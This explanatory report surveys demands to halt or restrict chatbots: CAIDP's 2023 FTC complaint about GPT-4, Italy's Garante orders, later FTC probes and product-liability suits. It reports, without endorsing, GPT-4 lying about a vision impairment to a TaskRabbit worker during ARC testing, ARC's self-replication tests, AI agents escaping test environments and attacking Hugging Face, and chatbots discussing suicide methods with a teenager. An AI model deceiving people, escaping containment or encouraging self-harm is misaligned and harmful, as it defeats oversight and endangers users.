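# Civil-society demands to halt or withdraw GPT-4 and other chatbots over present harms

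## The March 2023 complaint against GPT-4

Since early 2023, consumer groups, families and US state attorneys general have asked regulators and courts to stop companies from selling AI chatbots, or to limit how they sell them. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions in fluent prose. Most petitioners complain of present harms, which they say the products are already causing, such as deception, loss of privacy, bias or harm to children. Other campaigners want AI companies to stop because of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

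People who ask for a "stop" may want any of four different things:

- A halt to new releases keeps further models or versions off the market and leaves those already available in place.
- Withdrawal takes a product that people already use off the market, for a time or for good.
- Restriction keeps a product available but limits who may use it or what it may do, for example by barring minors.
- A training pause stops companies from building more capable models. By itself it changes nothing for models already in use.

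An early demand over present harm concerned GPT-4, a language model that the California company OpenAI had unveiled on 14 March 2023. On 30 March, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research organisation in Washington, complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law. According to Ars Technica's *GPT-4 poses too many risks and releases should be halted* (2023), subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, could already use GPT-4, and Microsoft had built it into its Bing search engine. CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, was a veteran privacy lawyer, and its research director, Merve Hickok, had testified to Congress about AI earlier that month.

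Any person or organisation may ask the FTC to open an investigation, according to *Anticompetitive Conduct, Consumer Protection Matters, and Other Commission Activities*. Under the US Code (2019), the FTC brings a case when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law and when it appears "to the Commission" that a case would serve the public. The agency's rules on consumer complaints, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), reserve its right to take whatever action it "deems appropriate". A complainant therefore cannot compel the FTC to act, and may not learn whether it is acting, because investigations before a formal charge are generally non-public (FTC, 2025).

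### The allegations and their evidence

CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) has 168 numbered paragraphs over 46 pages. Its legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Much of the complaint's evidence came from OpenAI, which had published a system card with GPT-4 describing the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. CAIDP quoted the *GPT-4 System Card* under most of its headings, and twice, after a run of quotations, charged that OpenAI had released the model "with full knowledge of these risks".

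On bias, CAIDP quoted OpenAI's finding that the model could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups". In OpenAI's example, some versions hedged when a tester asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI also wrote that its testers had focused more on how the model portrays people than on decisions about who gets opportunities or resources. CAIDP listed the federal laws against discrimination in credit, housing and employment, but did not identify any lender, landlord or employer that had used GPT-4 to make decisions.

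CAIDP's evidence on children came from a letter by Senator Michael Bennet about My AI, a chatbot that Snap had built with OpenAI's technology. When researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, My AI suggested ways to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. CAIDP could object to GPT-4 itself only on the grounds that OpenAI had described no child-safety checks in the system card and no measures to protect children.

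On cybersecurity, CAIDP cited a warning issued that week by Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals could use ChatGPT to write convincing fraud messages. It also cited the security firm Check Point, which had found people on criminal forums already using OpenAI's tools to write malicious software. CAIDP then quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 might lower "the cost of certain steps of a successful cyberattack", but left out the preceding clause, which said that GPT-4's abilities in this field "are not vastly superior to previous generations". OpenAI had also reported, further on, that outside experts found the model poor at building exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack.

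The privacy section of CAIDP's complaint came closest to identifying an injury that had already happened. In March 2023, ChatGPT had displayed some users' private chat histories to other users, and OpenAI had to suspend the feature. Ars Technica noted that a researcher had also found a way to take over other people's accounts, which OpenAI fixed after he reported it. The rest of the section is weaker because much of it concerns the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which the FTC does not enforce, and a feature for interpreting photographs that OpenAI had not yet made generally available.

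CAIDP also complained that OpenAI had kept the model's size, training data and training methods secret. O'Melveny's *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) remarked that CAIDP faulted OpenAI's transparency while quoting at length from two reports OpenAI had chosen to publish. Under "public safety", CAIDP pointed to a forecasting exercise in the system card, in which forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce the pressure on rival companies to race. OpenAI launched without that delay. Under the same heading, CAIDP also mentioned existential risk, but conceded that it "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority".

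CAIDP did not name any consumer whom GPT-4 had injured. The nearest candidates are the unnamed users whose chats ChatGPT had exposed, and Amazon, whose lawyer had warned staff that ChatGPT's output sometimes resembled internal company data. Several of the other examples involve older models, including a 2020 study of GPT-3 and extremist writing. The FTC does not need a named victim, since its 1980 policy statement on unfairness accepts that "a significant risk of concrete harm" can be enough. But the statement also rules out "trivial or merely speculative harms", and much of CAIDP's case concerned things that might happen. GPT-4 had been on the market for only sixteen days, so it is hard to see how CAIDP could have offered much more.

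Using the system card as an admission had a drawback, because OpenAI had written it partly as a defence. OpenAI explained that it often described an early version of the model to show the risks with minimal safeguards, and that the version it launched was in most cases much safer. It had engaged more than 50 outside experts and let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC found the model ineffective at this. CAIDP's claim to the FTC that "no independent assessment was undertaken prior to deployment" is true only if "independent" excludes testers OpenAI had selected. CAIDP had some grounds for that reading, since ARC never had access to the final version.

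### False answers under the two tests

Section 5 prohibits deceptive practices and unfair ones, with a separate test for each. Under the policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency does not have to find that the seller actually misled anyone. Under the unfairness test, which is now in the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

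CAIDP's most developed allegation was that GPT-4 confidently states falsehoods. For example, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber might ask about a tax deduction, get a fluent but wrong answer, and file an incorrect return. GPT-4 undoubtedly gave such answers. OpenAI wrote that it tends "to make up facts, to double-down on incorrect information", often more convincingly than earlier models. OpenAI added that errors can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who have found it right on subjects they know stop checking.

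Two parts of the deception test favour CAIDP. Accuracy is a central characteristic of a product that answers questions, and the FTC presumes that information about central characteristics is material. OpenAI's remarks on misplaced trust suggest that a reasonable person could well believe the answer. CAIDP would have more difficulty showing that OpenAI made the claim. It argued that what engineers call hallucinations "should best be understood as 'deception'", an idea it borrowed from researchers at the AI company DeepMind, who meant a false belief that a model causes in its user. Consumer law is concerned with what a seller did, and nobody at OpenAI had told the subscriber anything about tax.

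CAIDP's most vivid example has the same defect. CAIDP wrote that GPT-4 had tricked a person into helping it past a CAPTCHA, the online puzzle that screens out automated programs. OpenAI said this happened during ARC's testing, when a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit asked whether he was dealing with a robot and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 could produce a lie, but not that OpenAI misled a customer about its product.

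The FTC's 1983 statement offers better arguments. It says that a sale implies that the product is fit for the purposes for which the company sells it. It also lists the sale of "systematically defective products or services without adequate disclosures" among practices that have counted as deceptive. Under either argument, the deceptive act is the sale of GPT-4, and the false answers are evidence of the defect. A third possible argument was that OpenAI's test results misled buyers about the model's ability. If they did, the FTC would have had an ordinary case of a false performance claim. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent. CAIDP gave the issue one paragraph, quoting the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who suspected that OpenAI might have tested GPT-4 on questions from its training data.

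OpenAI would probably have argued that it had warned people, since it said on its website that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". But the FTC holds that "pro forma" disclaimers may not cure a misleading message, because reasonable people often do not read them. CAIDP also cited an FTC blog post from that March, in which the agency wrote that warning customers about misuse is "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors". That post was about people who abuse a tool to deceive others, not honest customers like the subscriber with the tax return. A deception case would probably have depended on how prominently OpenAI displayed its warnings, and CAIDP gave no evidence on that.

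The unfairness test is harder for CAIDP to meet. A wrong tax return costs money, and the FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial, but CAIDP offered no estimate of how often GPT-4 was wrong or what the errors cost. The evidence is mixed on whether users could avoid the harm. They could check the answer elsewhere, and OpenAI urged developers to tell them so. OpenAI also observed, however, that people use the model in fields where they lack the expertise to spot a mistake, and the FTC accepts that some precautions are too expensive to expect of consumers.

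CAIDP's argument is weakest on benefits. It recited this element of the test but never did the weighing. The FTC weighs an injury against the benefits of the practice that causes it, so the result depends on how the unfair practice is defined. If the practice is selling GPT-4 at all, everything useful that people do with it counts in OpenAI's favour, but far less counts if the practice is selling it without prominent warnings or outside testing. CAIDP would have had a stronger case with the narrower definition, but that definition points towards an order to warn and test rather than a halt. The agency also considers the burden a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate, and a halt is a greater burden than a warning.

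### Voluntary principles as public policy

Besides alleging injury, CAIDP argued that GPT-4 fell short of "established public policies", a phrase from the FTC Act. It cited two sets of policies, neither of which binds companies. The OECD AI Principles are a 2019 recommendation by the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, including the United States. The Universal Guidelines for AI date from 2018, and more than 300 experts and 70 organisations have endorsed them.

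Under the statute, the FTC "may consider" such policies along with other evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. CAIDP quoted this limit in a footnote but left it out of the main text, which said the agency "is expected to consider" public policy, a stronger phrase than the statute's.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the FTC treated an offence against public policy as one of three signs of unfairness. It narrowed this in its 1980 statement, saying that a policy on which it relies heavily should be widely shared and appear in formal sources such as statutes or court decisions. In a later speech, the FTC (2003) said it had "moved away from public policy and towards consumer injury". The Universal Guidelines do not meet the 1980 standard. The OECD principles come closer because the US government endorsed them, but no statute or court decision had adopted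 them as a rule for companies.

CAIDP could have partly answered this objection by noting that the FTC also wrote in 1980 that public policy matters more when "objective evidence of consumer injury is difficult to obtain", which fits a product two weeks old. The principles could therefore have strengthened some evidence of injury but not replaced it, which was a problem because the complaint identified no injured consumer. The privacy group EPIC (2024) nevertheless repeated the "established public policy" argument in a later complaint about OpenAI, this time citing a presidential executive order.

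CAIDP's use of FTC guidance raises a similar problem. Its complaint opened by stating that the FTC "has declared" that AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound". The words come from a 2020 blog post by the director of the agency's consumer-protection bureau. The post indicates how the agency is likely to read Section 5, but it does not bind companies as a formal FTC trade rule would. According to the FTC's overview, a company that knowingly breaks such a rule faces civil penalties. If a company ignored the blog post, the agency would still have to prove a breach of Section 5 itself.

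### What CAIDP asked for

CAIDP wanted the FTC to investigate OpenAI and to find that the commercial release of GPT-4 broke the law. In paragraph 168 it then asked the agency to:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI;
- require independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment;
- require compliance with the FTC's AI guidance before further deployment;
- require independent assessment throughout the life of GPT products;
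- set up a public system for reporting incidents with GPT-4;
- begin writing baseline standards for all generative AI products;
- provide any other relief it found necessary.

The main demand changed from one document to the next. CAIDP (2023) promised to seek a "moratorium" in a letter posted on its case page ten days before filing. The demand in the headline of CAIDP's (2023) press release differs from the one in the text.

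| Where the demand appears | Wording | What it would stop on a plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of 20 March | "a moratorium on the release of further commercial versions of GPT" | New versions |
| Complaint, opening summary | "enjoin further commercial releases of GPT-4" | New releases of this one model |
| Complaint, paragraph 168 | "halt further commercial deployment of GPT" | New releases of any GPT model, and perhaps new uses of existing ones |
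| Press release, headline | "suspension of large language model sales, including GPT-4" | Current sales as well as new ones |
| Press release, text | Suspend "further deployment" until OpenAI complies with FTC guidance | As in paragraph 168, with a condition for lifting it |

To enjoin is to forbid by court order. None of the wordings explicitly requires OpenAI to take GPT-4 away from existing users. The headline comes nearest, because customers paid for GPT-4 by the month or by the amount of text, and suspending sales of such a service in effect withdraws it. Paragraph 168 can just barely be read the same way, since CAIDP defined "GPT" as the whole family of models, and each day that OpenAI runs a model for paying customers could be called "further deployment". The rest of the list counts against this reading, because a system for reporting incidents with GPT-4 has a purpose only if people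 go on using GPT-4. The most natural reading is that CAIDP asked for a halt to new releases until OpenAI met certain conditions.

CAIDP also blurred the distinction between pausing training and suspending deployment. The previous day, AI researchers and executives had asked for a training pause in an open letter. CAIDP described the letter as a call to suspend "further deployment" and said that this was "precisely the focus" of its own complaint.

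If GPT-4 was already deceiving people, as CAIDP alleged, a halt to new releases would have left the deception in place. It might also have kept customers on a worse product. A similar halt a month earlier would have kept OpenAI's previous model as the best one available. In the company's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than that model at avoiding invented facts about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented additions to a text that a user had supplied. CAIDP could have answered that a model which errs less often but more persuasively is no safer. OpenAI's remarks on misplaced trust lend that argument some support, but CAIDP did not make it in connection with the remedy.

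### OpenAI's response and the critics

Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, reported the filing and a parallel call from European consumer groups. OpenAI had not answered a request for comment by then. Six days after the complaint, the company published a general statement, *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which addressed many of the same issues without mentioning CAIDP. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release. It said the new model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to produce factual content. Users had to be 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, and the company was "looking into" ways to verify their age.

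Both percentages are comparisons with an older model, not measures of how often GPT-4 was wrong. OpenAI answered CAIDP more directly by arguing that laboratory testing can reveal only so much, and that learning from real-world use is "a critical component" of releasing safer systems over time. If that is right, a halt would delay the discovery of the faults that worried CAIDP. CAIDP asked for outside assessment before release because it believed the public should not have to serve as the test. In its statement, OpenAI did not commit to an assessor who could hold up a launch, although it did say that regulation was needed to make sure developers carry out rigorous safety evaluations.

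Most public criticism that week was of the open letter. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Meyer described as pro-Big Tech, responded to the letter that "Skynet is not on the horizon", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The remark hardly applies to CAIDP's case, which rested on leaked chats and false answers. O'Melveny's lawyers addressed the complaint itself, noting that competition policy usually favours faster innovation and that the United States might lose its lead over China if there were a pause. They also doubted that the FTC had the power to grant everything CAIDP requested.

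O'Melveny's practical objection was that CAIDP was unlikely to bring about a pause "in the immediate future", even if the FTC took its side. The FTC can seek an injunction in federal court or issue an order after its own administrative proceedings, but the firm thought the agency would probably have to investigate first to establish a reason to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law. New rules would take even longer, since the FTC must show that a practice is prevalent and hold hearings.

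## How regulators answered this and later requests

The FTC does not appear to have replied publicly to CAIDP. In an undated statement to the agency, reproduced on CAIDP's case page, the group said it had "not even received an acknowledgement". It pointed out that the FTC had announced its investigation of Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI

On 10 July 2023 CAIDP filed a supplement with further evidence. Three days later, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, and the Washington Post published the agency's civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents and written answers. In the 20-page demand, the FTC asked about OpenAI's privacy and security practices and about harm to consumers, including to their reputations. It asked how OpenAI trained and tested its models, how the company had dealt with the March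 leak of users' chats, and how it handled false statements about real people.

CAIDP later wrote that the demand "closely traces" the issues in its complaint. The two documents overlap, but that is weak evidence that the complaint prompted the demand. The leak, the system card and ChatGPT's false statements were public knowledge, and an FTC lawyer who had never read the complaint would probably have asked about them too. The supplement is an even less likely cause, since the FTC would have had to draft and send its demand within three days.

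A demand of this kind obliges a company to answer questions but does not stop it from selling its product. CAIDP therefore tried again on 14 November 2023, with a second supplement of 37 pages and a letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan. It cited enforcement by agencies abroad, new problems with ChatGPT and commitments that it said OpenAI had broken. In its announcement, CAIDP urged the FTC to continue the investigation and order safeguards for ChatGPT. It did not repeat its call for a halt there, but left it on the case page. In July 2024, CAIDP published a report titled *Still No Guardrails*.

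The FTC does not appear to have issued an order against OpenAI as a result of this investigation, or announced that it closed it. The agency's investigations are generally non-public, so this one could still be open, or the FTC could have dropped it quietly. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the agency a reason to drop it by calling for a review of investigations begun under the previous administration, in case they burdened AI innovation too heavily.

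### EPIC's complaint and the deletion remedy

In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed its own complaint about OpenAI with the FTC. It focused on what other businesses and users do with OpenAI's models, whereas CAIDP had objected to the release of a model. EPIC asked for an injunction and the deletion of data.

The FTC has used deletion in ways that come close to withdrawal, as in two settlements described on CAIDP's case page. In 2021, a photo app developer accused of deceiving customers about facial recognition and about keeping their pictures had to delete the models it had built and the pictures of users who had closed their accounts. In 2022, a company that had improperly collected children's data had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

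A company ordered to destroy a model can no longer sell it. This remedy would be drastic for a large language model, because developers have no reliable way to remove the influence of some of the training data and keep the rest. The FTC would first have to establish that OpenAI had obtained or used the data unlawfully. The agency does not appear to have acted publicly on EPIC's complaint.

### Companion chatbots and rogue agents

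On 11 September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, make money from users' engagement, and enforce their age limits. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study usually leads to a report, but the FTC does not appear to have published one yet.

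On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents, programs that perform tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

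A senior FTC official quoted in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) said that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The official said the attack had made the matter more urgent, and did not mention a petition from any consumer group.

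On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The marketing materials could show what the companies told their customers, which CAIDP had offered little evidence about. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

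In the latest known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to an FTC spokesperson, people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

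### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, the day CAIDP filed its complaint in Washington, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante had started an inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports of the ChatGPT leak, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

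Just after CAIDP filed, the European consumer organisation BEUC called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots, because the EU's planned AI Act would take years to come into effect. BEUC's deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, said that "public authorities must reassert control over them". The Garante had already decided to do more than BEUC was asking for.

The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a data-protection authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The order did not mention taking ChatGPT off the market, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing their account details and whatever they type. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that OpenAI complied by blocking access from all of Italy.

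The Garante's grounds were also easier to establish than those CAIDP needed. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists two: OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, and lacked a sufficient legal basis for gathering so much personal data to train its models. The Garante could judge the first largely by reading OpenAI's website. It did not have to show that anyone had lost money, or weigh the injury against ChatGPT's benefits, as the FTC must when it calls a practice unfair.

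OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April and spoke with its board by video two days later. The Garante then set out nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, before the authority would suspend its order:

- publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data for training, including data about people who have never used ChatGPT;
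- let those people object to the use of their data;
- let people correct false information about themselves in ChatGPT's answers, or have it erased if correction is technically impossible;
- show users the privacy notice before they register, or when existing users return;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
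- give users a way to object to such training if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away those who say they are under 18.

The other two requirements had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a campaign in the Italian media by 15 May to tell people that it had probably collected their data, and submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. OpenAI had added opt-out forms, a fuller privacy policy, a way to erase inaccurate information, and a page welcoming Italian users back with links to the new notices. Privacy Laws & Business reported that OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe.

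These were real gains for privacy, but OpenAI did not have to retrain the model or show that it made fewer mistakes. The only condition on false answers covered false information about people, so it would not have helped a user who got a wrong answer about tax law. The age question was also weak, since a child could get past it by lying. The Garante evidently knew this, as it also demanded a plan for proper age checks.

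### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its inquiry after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first under the GDPR over generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had never run the media campaign ordered in April 2023, and required the company to run a new one for six months.

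OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the lead authority for a company that handles data across several EU countries is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante had started formal proceedings three weeks earlier and did not decide the case until November.

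The Garante argued that the alleged breaches were complete before the Irish authority took over, and that only continuing breaches had to go to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's data-protection authorities coordinate their work. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. On the Garante's reading, a court would have had to examine the breaches just to decide who could judge them. The court's reading is more workable, but it also lets a company move a pending case to another country by setting up a subsidiary there.

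The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will now take up the allegations, but whether and when it will do so is uncertain. Other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*. Because the court annulled the fine, OpenAI has paid nothing for the alleged breaches. The Garante's four-week emergency order had a far greater effect on the product than its other actions.

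### The DeepSeek block

In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a chatbot from two affiliated Chinese companies, and this time a consumer group had asked it to. By 27 January people had downloaded the app an estimated 2.6 million times, according to Euroconsumers' *The full story of DeepSeek* (2025). The next day Euroconsumers, an alliance of consumer organisations, and its Italian member Altroconsumo sent the Garante an analysis of DeepSeek's privacy policy. They objected that DeepSeek sent personal data to China without proper safeguards and gave no details about checking ages or handling children's data. In its complaint, Euroconsumers (2025) asked for an urgent temporary restriction under Article 58(2)(f) and for warnings or reprimands.

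The Garante wrote to the companies the same day and, according to Euroconsumers, gave them until 17 February to answer. They replied on 29 January that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could log in. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

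Euroconsumers presented the block as a success for its campaign. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* confirms that the Garante received Altroconsumo's complaint. The authority also used the power that the complainants had named. But its order did not mention the complaint, and the product was already in the news worldwide.

The companies' reply probably did more to cause the block. The Garante had been prepared to wait almost three weeks for information but stopped waiting once the companies denied that the law applied to them. In its press release *Artificial Intelligence* (Garante Privacy, 2025), it called their reply wholly insufficient. It also went further than the complainants had asked, making the limitation "definitive" rather than temporary while its inquiry continued.

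The order covered only the service that the two companies run. DeepSeek's model is open-source, as D'Ottavio notes, so an order of this kind cannot stop other people from running copies they already have on their own computers.

### Why Italy could act in days

The Garante can order a company to stop processing data without going to court. In an emergency its president can act alone, as he did over ChatGPT. The full board ratified that order nine days later. A company may appeal afterwards, but the DeepSeek order took effect as soon as the companies received it, and disobeying it could bring criminal penalties as well as fines. The FTC, by contrast, needs a court order or a completed administrative case before it can force a company to stop.

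The Garante could also act on its own because neither company had a recognised base in the EU at the time. A national authority that wanted to block ChatGPT today would normally have to leave the matter to Ireland's regulator. The national authority could still take provisional measures under Article 66 of the GDPR if people's rights needed urgent protection, but ADVANT Nctm describes that route as exceptional.

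### A toy bear and a government contract

Consumer groups have also taken their demands directly to companies and to government buyers. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of AI toys, including FoloToy's talking teddy bear Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes with them. FoloToy took the bear off sale within days, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models because FoloToy had broken its rules.

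FoloToy began selling Kumma again before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing. PIRG had obtained the withdrawal without legal power or help from a regulator, but the manufacturer decided for itself when the problem was solved. The case fits EPIC's concern about third-party uses, since the danger came from a product that another company had built on OpenAI's model. It also suggests that a model's supplier can act as a kind of regulator, because a toy like this cannot hold a conversation without access to the model.

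Public Citizen, a US consumer-advocacy group, led the other effort, over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. That same month, the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In late August a coalition of more than 30 groups sent a letter to the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI, asking it to bar Grok from the federal government. This restriction would have left Grok available to the public. The groups argued that Grok failed the administration's own requirement that AI models bought by the government be truthful and neutral. About four weeks later, the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each.

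## Lawsuits to take chatbots offline or restrict them

A court has to deal with a properly filed claim unless the parties settle first, whereas regulators, toy companies and government buyers can ignore complaints. Families began suing chatbot companies in 2024, mainly under product-liability law, and US states followed with consumer-protection suits.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a product-liability case, a person injured by a product seeks compensation from the company that made or sold it. Under strict liability, which most US states apply, the plaintiff must show that the product had a defect or lacked a necessary warning, and that this caused the injury, but does not have to show that the company was careless.

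Courts use two main tests for a defective design, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Florida argues that nobody expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and plaintiffs usually describe a safer design that the company could have used. A failure-to-warn claim can succeed even if the design was acceptable, provided the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn about it.

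CAIDP could complain to the FTC about the risk of harm without identifying an injured customer. A family suing for damages must prove an actual injury and link it to the product, usually with saved chatbot conversations. But the family can demand the company's internal documents, and the company must respond.

The usual remedy is money. An injunction is harder to get, especially in federal court, where plaintiffs must show that they personally face a real threat of future injury. Parents who have already taken an app away from their child may struggle to show this. OpenAI made a similar argument against a man who wanted it barred from operating in Hawaii. *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the company told the judge that potential future harms to the state were not an injury to him.

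### The demand to take Character.AI offline

Two Texas families made the clearest demand for withdrawal. In December 2024 they sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in A.F. v. Character Technologies. The company's service, Character.AI, lets people talk to companion chatbots. One family had a 17-year-old son with autism who had become withdrawn and begun to harm himself. When he complained to a chatbot that his parents limited his screen time, it expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other family said their 11-year-old daughter had encountered sexualised conversations on the service since she was nine.

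Besides damages, the families asked the court to order Character.AI offline until the defendants could show that they had fixed its defects. This shutdown would have applied to adults too. The families also wanted limits on the use of children's data and a warning that the product was unsuitable for minors.

It is unclear what would have counted as a cure, because nobody can check in advance everything a chatbot might write. A judge would probably have had to settle for a list of safeguards, and could have ordered those without closing the service first. The court does not appear to have ruled on the demand.

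### The safeguards sought in Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at 16. He had talked for months to ChatGPT while it ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. His parents alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help write a note. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations.

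The Raines, whose son had died, claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They asked for restrictions on ChatGPT, but not for ChatGPT or GPT-4o to be taken off the market. OpenAI would have to verify users' ages, obtain parents' consent for minors and give parents controls. ChatGPT would have to refuse questions about suicide methods, end conversations that turned to them, and alert parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts. The Raines also sought warnings about emotional dependence, limits on marketing to minors, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

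A judge can enforce these demands more easily than a general order to make the product safe, because an auditor can check whether a company has installed parental controls. But some could do harm. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT will alert a parent may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and one whose parents are abusive may have good reason to. Ending a conversation abruptly could also leave someone in a crisis with nobody to talk to.

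### Florida's suit and its September motion

Kentucky had already sued Character.AI, seeking a permanent injunction, penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and also named Altman as a defendant. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and added claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community.

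Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' verified consent. It also sought damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Finally, it asked the court to find that selling and distributing ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance, and to prohibit acts that break nuisance law. Read literally, those last two requests would end sales in Florida. But the state did not expressly ask for ChatGPT to go offline, and its requests for warnings and parental consent make sense only if people keep using it. At the press conference, Uthmeier acknowledged that ChatGPT can be used for "good things", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

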